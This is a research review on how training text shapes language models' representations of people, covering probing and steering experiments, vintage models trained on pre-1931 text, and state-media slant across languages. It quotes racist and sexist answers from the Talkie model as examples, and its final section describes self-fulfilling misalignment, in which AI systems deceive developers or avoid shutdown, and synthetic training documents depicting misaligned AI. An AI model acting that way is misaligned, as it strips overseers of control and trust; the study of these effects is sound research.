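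Gemma's extra virtue is harder to find in these answers. When Stephan reported the problem within the company or to the regulator, people mentioned duty in 72 to 74% of answers and Gemma in 35%. Gemma mentioned concern for others more often than people did when he reported it within the company (87% against 49%), but less often when he went to the regulator (19% against 54%). Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, which may have left out some motives. Still, the results suggest that Gemma's extra virtue depends partly on the model being asked to rate virtue.

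### Changing the representation

To steer Gemma, Wu and Shi took the average activity for texts that state a motive, subtracted the average for texts that state its opposite, and added a multiple of the difference at the position where Gemma answers:

new activity = old activity + α × (average for motive − average for opposite)

At α = 1, the researchers added the whole difference. Before steering, Gemma's average rating for intent to harm was 0.70 points below the human average. At α = 0.88, that gap closed and the gap for self-interest nearly closed. For duty and concern for others, the researchers steered towards the opposite motive. The rating for concern for others reached the human level at α = 0.27. The rating for duty barely changed up to α = 0.8, then dropped sharply to 0.80 points below the human level at α = 1.

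Steering towards one motive also changed the ratings of others. For example, steering towards intent to harm raised Gemma's rating of concern for others, which was already too high. No single steering intervention reproduced the human ratings of all four motives. In a related test, random directions of the same size mostly stopped the model from giving a digit, so the motive directions are not arbitrary. But the success of steering doesn't prove that malice was missing, because a strong enough intervention might also overcome a mechanism that was suppressing malice later in the model.

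### What probes can miss

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later steps don't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma 2 9B, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They broke the model's activity down into thousands of features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those that most affected the model's answers. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

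Wu and Shi ran into the same difficulty. They measured the missing malice along their harm probe's direction, but pushing Gemma's activity along that direction had almost no effect on the rating, and much larger pushes destroyed the model's ability to answer. Steering changed the answers only when they pushed along the difference between the averages.

Researchers can also fail to find information that a model does hold. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which three methods failed to read an answer from a model's activity, although in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model that activity could still steer the output. A linear probe can also miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences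 more accurately than linear ones. Wu and Shi accept that a reading near zero means only that they found no signal along their chosen direction.

A probe's results also depend on its training examples. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to distinguish German texts by people from texts by AI. On short chat messages, a classifier that only counted words did better than the probes. A probe trained on newspaper articles tended to mistake human chat messages for AI ones and vice versa. Probes trained on stories about dogs and landlords could fail on medical fraud in the same way, which is why the versions with an openly stated motive matter so much.

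Role-play may also explain the gap between Gemma's internal activity and its answers. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), prompting a model to speak as a historical figure changes its statements without much changing its internal representation of what is true. Gemma was answering as a simulated German, so its stated rating may be the character's, while the internal reading reflects the model's own interpretation of the story. But real Germans mostly gave lower ratings for duty and concern for others, so this explanation would require Gemma's simulation to be inaccurate.

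### Impressions of the person asking

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied how models represent the people who write to them. They had three small open models each write about 275,000 messages as users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Then they showed each model its own messages and asked either whether the author seemed warm or cold, or whether the author seemed competent or incompetent.

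When asked to judge the author of a message as the user in the conversation ("What is your impression of me?"), the models did little better than chance. They called the author warm in 96 to 100% of cases, although only about half of the messages came from warm characters. They did better when judging the author as a third person. Linear probes did better still, with 80 to 90% accuracy for warmth and 75 to 85% for competence. So the models' activity distinguished friendly users from hostile ones, even though the models told nearly all of them that they were warm. This is much closer to suppression than anything Wu and Shi found. However, a model may handle flattering a user differently from judging a stranger.

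The probes also predicted how the models behaved. On 2,000 real messages, another model gave higher marks to replies when the probes rated the user as warm and competent. The models hedged more with users the probes rated as less competent. Deas and McKeown did not steer the models, so the impressions may not have caused the worse replies, since a confused message is harder to answer well regardless of the model's impression of its author.

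One result resembles an imprint of social stereotypes. Deas and McKeown compared texts in African American Language, a variety of English, with versions of the same texts in the variety that most white Americans use. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B rated the writers of the African American Language versions as much less competent and slightly less warm. A questionnaire would probably not reveal this, because the models readily praise everyone. The researchers say they do not know what in the pretraining data or process produces such impressions.

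### Training text or post-training?

Wu and Shi planned to compare Gemma with its base model, which could have shown whether post-training removed the malice, but the comparison failed. The base model hardly used the rating scale: its average ratings for opposite motives were only about half a point apart, compared with more than two points after post-training. For self-interest and concern for others, no layer passed the researchers' checks. In the two layers that passed for intent to harm, the base model's internal readings were no higher than the finished model's. This is weak evidence that post-training did not remove the malice, but the base model was also given a different prompt, with four example ratings. One of them gave a low score to the idea that a neighbour lent a ladder to annoy a family.

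The results for the base models in Deas and McKeown's study are also inconclusive. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B called only 48% of its users warm, compared with 96% after post-training, which suggests that post-training taught it to flatter. But the other two base models called nearly everyone warm, and all three called nearly everyone competent.

Post-training can change what a model says without erasing what it represents. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training on 84 prompts, most of them political. Asked to continue a sentence about a conservative think tank, the base model wrote in the think tank's voice, while the post-trained assistant neutrally listed the think tank's positions. Tam argues that the partisan structure remains inside the assistant, because steering can still bring out partisan text. However, the range of the internal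 probe scores shrank to less than a quarter of what it had been before post-training. Tam also cautions that the probe came from the assistant, so its scores for the base model may not measure partisanship.

Laubrock made a more careful comparison, using models whose developers had released versions from several stages of training. Probes trained on a base model still worked on the post-trained model when they read activity at the words of the text, but they worked much less well at the position where the model answers. Wu and Shi took all their readings at the answer position, so they may have measured a state that post-training had already changed, and could have missed signs of malice at the words of the story. Laubrock also found that post-training made models worse on average at telling human from AI text, but helped several of them judge negated statements that their base versions represented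 correctly but answered badly.

Training text could have led Gemma to leave malice out of its picture of whistleblowers without portraying them as saints. Writers who give a character a grudge usually mention it, so a good predictor of text may learn that a character without a stated grudge probably has none. People reading the same story can also draw on their experience of colleagues who had grudges that nobody mentioned. Gemma's free-text answers fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the possibility that post-training taught it not to accuse people without evidence.

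## What does a model learn from the writing of a single era?

Wu and Shi could not tell whether Gemma's picture of whistleblowers came from its pretraining text or from post-training, and they had no Gemma pretrained on different text to compare it with. Several groups have made this kind of comparison possible by pretraining models only on text from before a chosen year.

A cutoff year is a crude filter because it removes every later fact and change of opinion, but it spares researchers from deciding which documents are slanted. A modern assistant writing as a Victorian has to keep all that later material out of its answer, whereas a model with a cutoff has no later knowledge to suppress, as Kocur (2026) points out in *Wieszcz-XIX*. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) add in *Introducing talkie* that nearly all current models learned from the web, either directly or through the outputs of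 other models. Something that seems true of language models in general may therefore be true only of those trained on the web, and models trained on old books help to show which is the case.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter language model that Levine and colleagues pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They also pretrained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Any consistent difference between the two models should therefore come from the training text, which differs in quality as well as age.

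Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests overall. The two were similar in language understanding and numeracy, but Talkie was weaker on knowledge. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Modern wording can also put a model trained on old text at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. They kept scenes that need no modern knowledge, such as cooking, fishing and family life, and had Claude rewrite them in older English, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while that of Talkie, the model trained on old text, hardly changed, going from 51.2% to 52.3%, which left it almost level with Qwen. Qwen is the smaller model,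 so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model can learn a good deal about ordinary human routines from old books.

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* to see how far the cutoff limits the model's picture of the world. Surprise here is the model's loss on a description, in bits per byte.

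Average surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in three historical models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Surprise stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data probably included most of the events, so the rise isn't only due to descriptions of recent events being less predictable. However, unfamiliar words raise surprise as well as unexpected human behaviour, so a sentence about television would score high for Talkie even if the people in it did nothing unusual.

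Talkie can also do a little that its training text doesn't cover. Levine and colleagues put examples of Python programs in the prompt and gave models 100 attempts at each new programming problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

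### What Talkie says about people

In their critique *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), doctoral researchers in history and computer science, asked Talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It answered no, and added that "Black and white should be kept separate." They also quote an answer calling women intellectually inferior to men. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but warned in the same answer that a spark could still set Europe alight.

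These are single answers, and the critics chose theirs to show a problem. We can't tell from them how often Talkie answers this way or whether a differently worded question would get the opposite reply. There seems to be no systematic test of its attitudes to race, sex, class and empire. The closest is *The Economist*'s values survey, in which only Talkie fell outside the tolerant half of the map. The imprint hypothesis predicts this result, but Talkie also differs from the other models in size and post-training. Giving the same survey to Talkie's base model and its modern twin would be a better test.

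Talkie's corpus probably contained good arguments against the views that Polay and colleagues quote. John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, and W. E. B. Du Bois published *The Souls of Black Folk* in 1903. A model that weighed such books against prevailing opinion might have answered differently. But Talkie is weak by current standards, so its answers tell us little about what a much stronger model would infer from the same text. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model as capable as GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that enough old text exists to match the original ChatGPT. Researchers were still testing the 13-billion-parameter Talkie in September.

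Polay and colleagues object less to the cutoff than to the choice of sources. Talkie's developers used collections that were easy to obtain, which probably overrepresent white, male and elite writers. Much of what other people wrote was never printed, and most digitised handwriting has no machine-readable transcription. The historian Benjamin Breen reports signs of this skew in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura, 2026). When he asked 70 copies of Talkie for their profession, age and home, the characters they described were overwhelmingly male, surprisingly often lived in London, and included physicians, journalists and gentlemen.

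Breen also asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. In another conversation, Talkie named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current American president. The cutoff limits how recent Talkie's training text should be, but Talkie doesn't consistently write as someone living in 1930, so its statements about women or race can't be read as a sample of opinion from that year.

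### Scanning errors, leaks and modern judges

Everything in Talkie's corpus had to come from paper, and the software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on software transcriptions of old texts with models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. For the same amount of computation, the software transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance that the human ones did, or about 70% after simple automatic cleaning. Some of Talkie's shortfall against its twin could therefore come from transcription errors rather than from anything people believed before 1931.

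Later facts also leak into the training data. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it had some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced how two such leaks reached TypewriterLM, their own model with a 1913 cutoff. Library catalogues may date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes can pass the filter. TypewriterLM picked up information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. Kocur found 13 scans from the Internet Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, and the date field had flagged none of them.

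Such leaks seem small. The post-trained Talkie gave correct information about at most 0.9% of 1,025 events after its cutoff. But Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked facts, since a remark about women's abilities has no date attached. Leaked values would usually make the views of a model trained on old text look more modern, so they are more likely to hide a mark left by the period than to create one.

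Post-training is a more serious problem for anyone interpreting Talkie's conversations. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer pairs made from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, avoiding modern chat transcripts. Then they used reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. After the reinforcement learning, an earlier version began answering in the numbered-list style of web articles.

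Breen thinks the etiquette manuals shifted the chat persona back towards the late Victorian era, although the base model contains plenty of information about the 1920s. An answer about a woman's proper role may therefore reflect those few books more than the 260 billion tokens the model was trained on before them.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of post-training altogether. Their example answers use only words from a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, so some modern influence remains.

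### Other periods and languages

Other projects vary the period, and some vary the language. The table's last column comes from a test in which Luo and colleagues asked post-trained models about events before their cutoffs. A correct answer had to give the right year and add some accurate information.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | English, before 1931 | 34.5% |
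| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English, 1700–1913 | 6.2% |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Separate versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | Not tested |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | English, up to 1900 | 5.6% |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | Mostly British, 1800–1875 | 0% |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Up to 349 million | Polish, 1800–1918 | Not tested |

Ranke-4B, built by a team of economic historians, has versions with different cutoffs, which makes it a promising design for studying how a model's picture of people changes with its text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the approach to Classical Chinese. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements, so this effect is not limited to English or to Talkie's sources.

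In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) come closest to measuring attitudes to empire. They compared how close words were in their model's internal representations. "Progress" was close to "dominion", and the association between "time" and "factory" was 2.1 times as strong as in a modern model. Their corpus also contained five masculine pronouns for every feminine one. These results show that a model preserves patterns of word use, but not that it encodes a theory of empire. The model is also very weak. It describes a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", which Grigorian and Yaghoobian see as a clue to Victorian ways of thinking, but which could just as easily be nonsense.

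### Reading a model trained on novels

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) traced associations like these to separate parts of a model's internal activity. They trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters, Elizabeth Gaskell and George Eliot. The novels totaled only 7.6 million tokens, and the model writes convincing period dialogue that soon stops making sense.

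At each layer, the model's activity is a list of 896 numbers. A single number usually contributes to encoding many different concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list in a form that is easier to interpret. Its encoder turns the 896 numbers, x, into a longer list of between 2,688 and 4,480 units. It keeps the 50 most active units and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from those 50:

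z = the encoder's output, with all but the 50 largest values set to 0

training minimises the average squared difference between x and decoder(z)

Since the decoder has so few active units to work with, each unit tends to specialise in a pattern that recurs in the text. Nothing in this training labels the patterns. To find out what the units respond to, Mahran and Simbeck wrote 665 short prompts and tagged them with 11 concepts, including male, female, family, marriage, wealth and class. "The girl" has the tag female, while "His wife" has the tags marriage, female and male. For each unit and concept they calculated

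ΔP = P(unit active | concept present) − P(unit active | concept absent)

and discarded pairs in which this difference was zero or negative. They then ranked the remaining concepts by how well the unit's activity picked out prompts with that tag, and gave each unit a main concept and, where the evidence was strong enough, a second one.

The female category had the most units (121), and the male category had 74. Gender, family and marriage formed a connected group at every depth of the network. In the last layer, marriage was also strongly linked to wealth and society but only weakly to love, which fits novels in which characters often marry for money or security. Class hardly appeared as a separate concept. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that short prompts capture class poorly, so the links between marriage, wealth and society are better evidence of what the model learned about social position.

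They also conclude that the model encodes men as a distinct category and women mainly through their relations to other things. Their evidence is that the clearest single unit responded only to male prompts, while female units had links to nearly every other major concept. But about 8% of the units in each group had no second concept (6 of 74 male units and 10 of 121 female units). The contrast therefore depends on a few unusually clear units and on the pattern of links.

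The tags may have created some of those links. A unit that responds to wives will connect marriage with both sexes, whatever the novels say about them. The method shows which associations this model has, but without a comparison model trained on other text, it can't show which of them are specific to nineteenth-century novels. A model trained on today's web might connect gender, family and marriage too.

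### Do period models represent their period best?

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. It used 866 questions drawn from 187 texts, each specifying the date and often the kind of author. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead. One wrong option, from an 1882 report by the colonial government, credits Macaulay. A model with a single "old-fashioned" view of empire would have trouble with this question.

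Talkie's base model gave the real answer a higher probability than any wrong one in 24.9% of questions that call for a passage in a particular author's style, against 13.6% for its twin. On knowledge and inference questions, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. This is a controlled comparison of the effect of training text, but Talkie gives long answers in period phrasing a higher probability regardless of their content, so part of its lead is due to style.

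The ranking reversed when models wrote their own answers. On questions that ask for writing or dialogue from the period, the post-trained Talkie scored 32.9 out of 100, while GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4. Genuine period answers average 90. Models trained on modern text can evidently write from a historical point of view better than a model trained only on historical text. This supports the correction hypothesis about what a model can work out. However, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are also far more capable than Talkie, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of broader text from that of capability.

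The frontier models' errors exaggerated whatever differs most from modern social norms. The models made female characters too pious and used "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them. These mistakes seem to come from modern ideas about the past. The benchmark can't detect a similar caricature of people who published nothing, because its answers come mostly from published writing, and so disproportionately from the elite.

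## Can slanted sources tilt a model trained on ordinary web text?

Talkie's developers left out everything written after 1930. Most developers train on the open web, where any one slanted source is mixed in with many others. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies to test whether government-controlled media influence models trained this way. Five of the studies are about China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the news that papers print. Opinions about leaders and parliaments are only a small part of a model's picture of people, but here researchers can follow a known slant from its source into the training text and then look for it in models' answers.

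### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and call the combined set state-coordinated media. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, and counted a page as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped enough with those of a state-coordinated article. Most matching pages shared passages with an article rather than reprinting it whole.

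About 3.1 million (1.64%) of the 189 million Chinese documents matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had reached the collection through other websites.

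The researchers also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This exaggerates the difference, because they counted the matches by copied wording but the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for wording copied from Wikipedia too, the ratio was 12 to 1. On the other hand, none of these counts includes the critical articles that censorship kept off the web.

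Companies don't publish the training text of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what those models had memorised. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other web text, and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced the other ten almost exactly for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did so at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, even though the state phrases were harder to guess because their openings had more possible continuations. The models had therefore probably seen state-coordinated text in training, but a model can memorise these phrases without giving more favourable answers about the government.

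### Adding state news to a model

To test for cause and effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press (matched for broad topic, year and length), and a third on Chinese web pages without the state wording. They saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, then fine-tuned all the saved versions and the original model on the same 6,706 question-and-answer pairs, mostly in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and chose the more favourable one.

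After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would mean no change. Each training example was at most 512 tokens long, so this took no more than about 3.3 million tokens. Unscripted news and web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. Since the web pages had an effect, part of the shift came from training on Chinese text in general. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is therefore a better measure of what the scripts contributed.

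When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, both the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China is a democracy. The model trained on the same number of unscripted articles denied that China is an autocracy but described its political system as a hybrid.

The scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. The three languages rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with the Simplified Chinese of the articles. English answers also became more favourable, but less so.

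This experiment shows that state news can tilt a model, but not how much state news contributes to any tilt in a commercial model. The articles were almost the last text the model was trained on, and later training text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The fine-tuning afterwards was also very light compared with commercial post-training, and translating the fine-tuning data into Chinese was enough to weaken the effect. The main result did hold for the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

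### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from similar text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants chose the answer first written in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

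The researchers then used AI judges to compare four models' answers to a larger set of questions. Adjusting the judges' choices with a sample of human ratings barely changed the results.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% | 7.5 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 2.6 to 1 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 5.3 to 1 |

Several of the models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

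The gap also appeared in answers to questions from real people. Waight and colleagues tested the models on 822 Chinese-language prompts from a public record of ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model answered more favourably in Chinese. In a sample of 98 conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half the users asked ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay, so some of this slant probably ends up in text that people publish or hand in as their own.

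For the last study, the researchers chose 37 countries, such as Denmark, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Most text in such a language comes from people living under a single media system. They asked the four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language. The lower a country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer in its own language tended to be the more favourable one. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English ones were slightly more so. Questions about the United States in the same languages did not show this pattern, so the languages of less free countries do not simply make models more flattering in general.

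But English text could also produce this pattern. English-speaking journalists write harshly about Turkmenistan and admiringly about Denmark, so a Turkmen answer has much more room than a Danish one to be kinder than the English answer. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese gave mostly the same results, but people writing about Turkmenistan in Spanish may share the English view of it. The study shows that domestic and foreign accounts of a country differ more where the press is less free, but it can't show how much of that difference comes from state control of the media. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models.

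### The gap in larger and newer models

In both pairs of models in the table, the larger model had the wider gap between languages. Waight and colleagues describe this as an effect of size, but two pairs are not much evidence. GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-3.5 and had different post-training. The two Claude models make a better comparison because Anthropic released them together. Claude 3 Opus judged the answers of both, but it always compared two answers from the same model, so a preference for its own writing would not have favoured either language.

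Newer models still show the gap. For *Model Audit*, part of a website that accompanies the article, the researchers repeated the test on nine newer models from five developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The same models reproduced the pattern across countries in *Cross-National Audit*. Newer and larger models also complete more of the state phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Part of that increase may come from a change in method, since the researchers told the newer models to continue the text directly and allowed them longer answers.

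For default answers, this is evidence against the correction hypothesis. If more capable models converged on one best account of China's government and gave it to everyone, the gap should have narrowed.

However, a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the Chinese answers have become more slanted. In the invented example about strangers, only the strong model gave different answers for news and diaries. The language of a question is a similar clue to the kind of text that will follow, so a better predictor should use it more. The gap could also grow because English answers become more critical while Chinese ones stay the same.

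A small gap between a model's Chinese and English answers doesn't prove balance either. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Model Audit* quotes it describing the system in English as "whole-process people's democracy", the Chinese government's own phrase.

### Why one model gives two pictures

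A model could give different answers in different languages because it is predicting different writers. Its prediction would then be an average over the kinds of author who might be answering:

P(answer | question, language) = sum over authors of P(author | question, language) × P(answer | author, question)

When a question is asked in Chinese, the likely writer of the answer is more often a mainland newspaper and less often an American political scientist. On this account, the model's answer changes with the language because it is faithfully modelling different writers, even if it encodes exactly the same things about China in both cases.

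An explanation that credits the model with less ability is that it learns partly separate things in each language and fails to connect them. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research in which models answered factual questions more consistently across languages that shared more vocabulary. Shared vocabulary should matter little if the model is only inferring who is likely to be writing.

The Llama 2 experiment supports this second explanation. Traditional Chinese is the official script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and most people who write in Japanese have no reason to repeat the Publicity Department's scripts. A model that had learned how mainland newspapers write should have kept their opinions out of its Japanese answers. Llama 2 carried them over, which was a mistake even by the standard of predicting text. But it was trained on so little Chinese that it may have been unable to learn the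 distinction, and a stronger model might do better.

Even a model that predicts Chinese writers perfectly could be wrong about Chinese people. Censors and scriptwriters influence what gets published, so published opinion may differ a lot from what people say at home.

Some of the differences are factual errors. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. The chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin than in English. Some of the chatbots search the web before they answer, so the training text may not be the only source of these errors.

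When a model gives a critical account of China's government in English and a flattering one in Chinese, the same parameters produce both, so the model contains the critical account even when it gives the flattering one. The difference between the answers is therefore weak evidence of what the model could work out if asked to compare the two accounts, and much better evidence of what it says by default.

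### Text or developers?

The slant might come from the companies that build the models rather than from the text. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how positively the writer seemed to view the person. Describing people is closer to ordinary use than answering a questionnaire, but a higher rating could mean either that the description was more positive or that the model read it more positively.

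The researchers tagged the figures with 61 political themes, such as human rights or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings by theme for each combination of model and language. The combinations differed most along a scale running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell on the progressive side, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian fell on the conservative side. The most extreme positions also depended on the model. Google's Gemini was far to one side, and two models built for Arabic speakers were at the other end.

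Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from Western countries, China, Russia and the Arab world. But these regional averages partly reflect which languages the models answered in. The Russian models answered only in Russian and English, while several Western ones answered in all six languages. Comparisons within a single country and language are more informative. In English, Gemini was more favourable than other American models to figures associated with progressive values, while Grok leaned towards those associated with national sovereignty. In Chinese, Baidu's model was more supportive of China and Russia than Alibaba's. The language of the question can't explain these differences, so the developers must have done something differently.

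The cause could still be a choice of training text. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because companies reveal too little about how they build their models. One co-author, Tijl De Bie, also rejects the idea that some of the models are neutral. He told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved".

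The difference between developers can be larger than the one between languages. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found R1's answers more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both languages. For *Cross-Model Audit*, they put the nine newer models on a common scale, treating each model's Chinese and English answers as separate competitors. Each competitor gets a score s, chosen to fit the judges' decisions as well as possible:

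odds that i's answer is more favourable than j's = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages. It would beat the average model in about 98% of comparisons, or odds of about 40 to 1. Chinese law may be part of the reason. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

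Such rules can't explain why Claude and GPT models describe China's government more favorably in Chinese, and American companies have no obvious motive to train them that way. The companies may do more of their post-training in English, which would leave the Chinese answers closer to the pretraining text, but the slant would still come from that text. The evidence therefore suggests that text explains much of the gap between languages within one model, and that developers' choices, including what text they use, explain much of the gap between models.

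The language of a question also affects models' answers about countries other than China. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from American, Chinese and European developers 39 questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries. The models rated authoritarian leaders significantly more favourably in Mandarin than in English. Few of those leaders are Chinese, so the result fits the earlier study's more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea.

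Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used the F-scale, a psychological questionnaire from 1950 that measures authoritarian attitudes. Several of its statements are about people in general, such as the claim that they divide into the weak and the strong. Most models disagreed with the statements on average, but disagreed less in Mandarin. On a scale from 1 to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement that young people most need strict discipline and determination rose from 2.67 in English to 4.00 in Mandarin. Llama 4 Maverick's agreement that an insult to honour should always be punished rose from 1.33 to 3.00.

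State media may have contributed to these differences, but Mandarin speakers might also agree with such statements more than English speakers do. In that case, the models would be describing two groups of writers fairly accurately. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found only a slight shift when researchers asked about values in Chinese, so the effect of language may depend heavily on the subject. The effect should be strongest on subjects where a government coordinates what people write, and China's government does this most for leaders and political institutions.

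## Do effects of pretraining text survive later training?

Waight and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 only lightly after training it on state news, and heavier commercial post-training might erase a slant learned from that news. The best controlled experiments on this question varied the training text about AI systems rather than about people. Applying their results to a model's picture of people is therefore an inference, and text about people may well have different effects.

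Researchers chose AI as the subject because of a worry called self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developers or users did not intend, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. AI systems do such things in many novels, film plots and research papers on the web. A model may learn from this text how an AI behaves, then behave that way itself when a developer tells it that it is an AI.

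### Four models with different reading about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. The default model trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another model, a keyword filter removed most documents that discuss AI, about 9% of the collection. The remaining two trained on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of artificial news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents, while in the other's it takes the aligned action and the text explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

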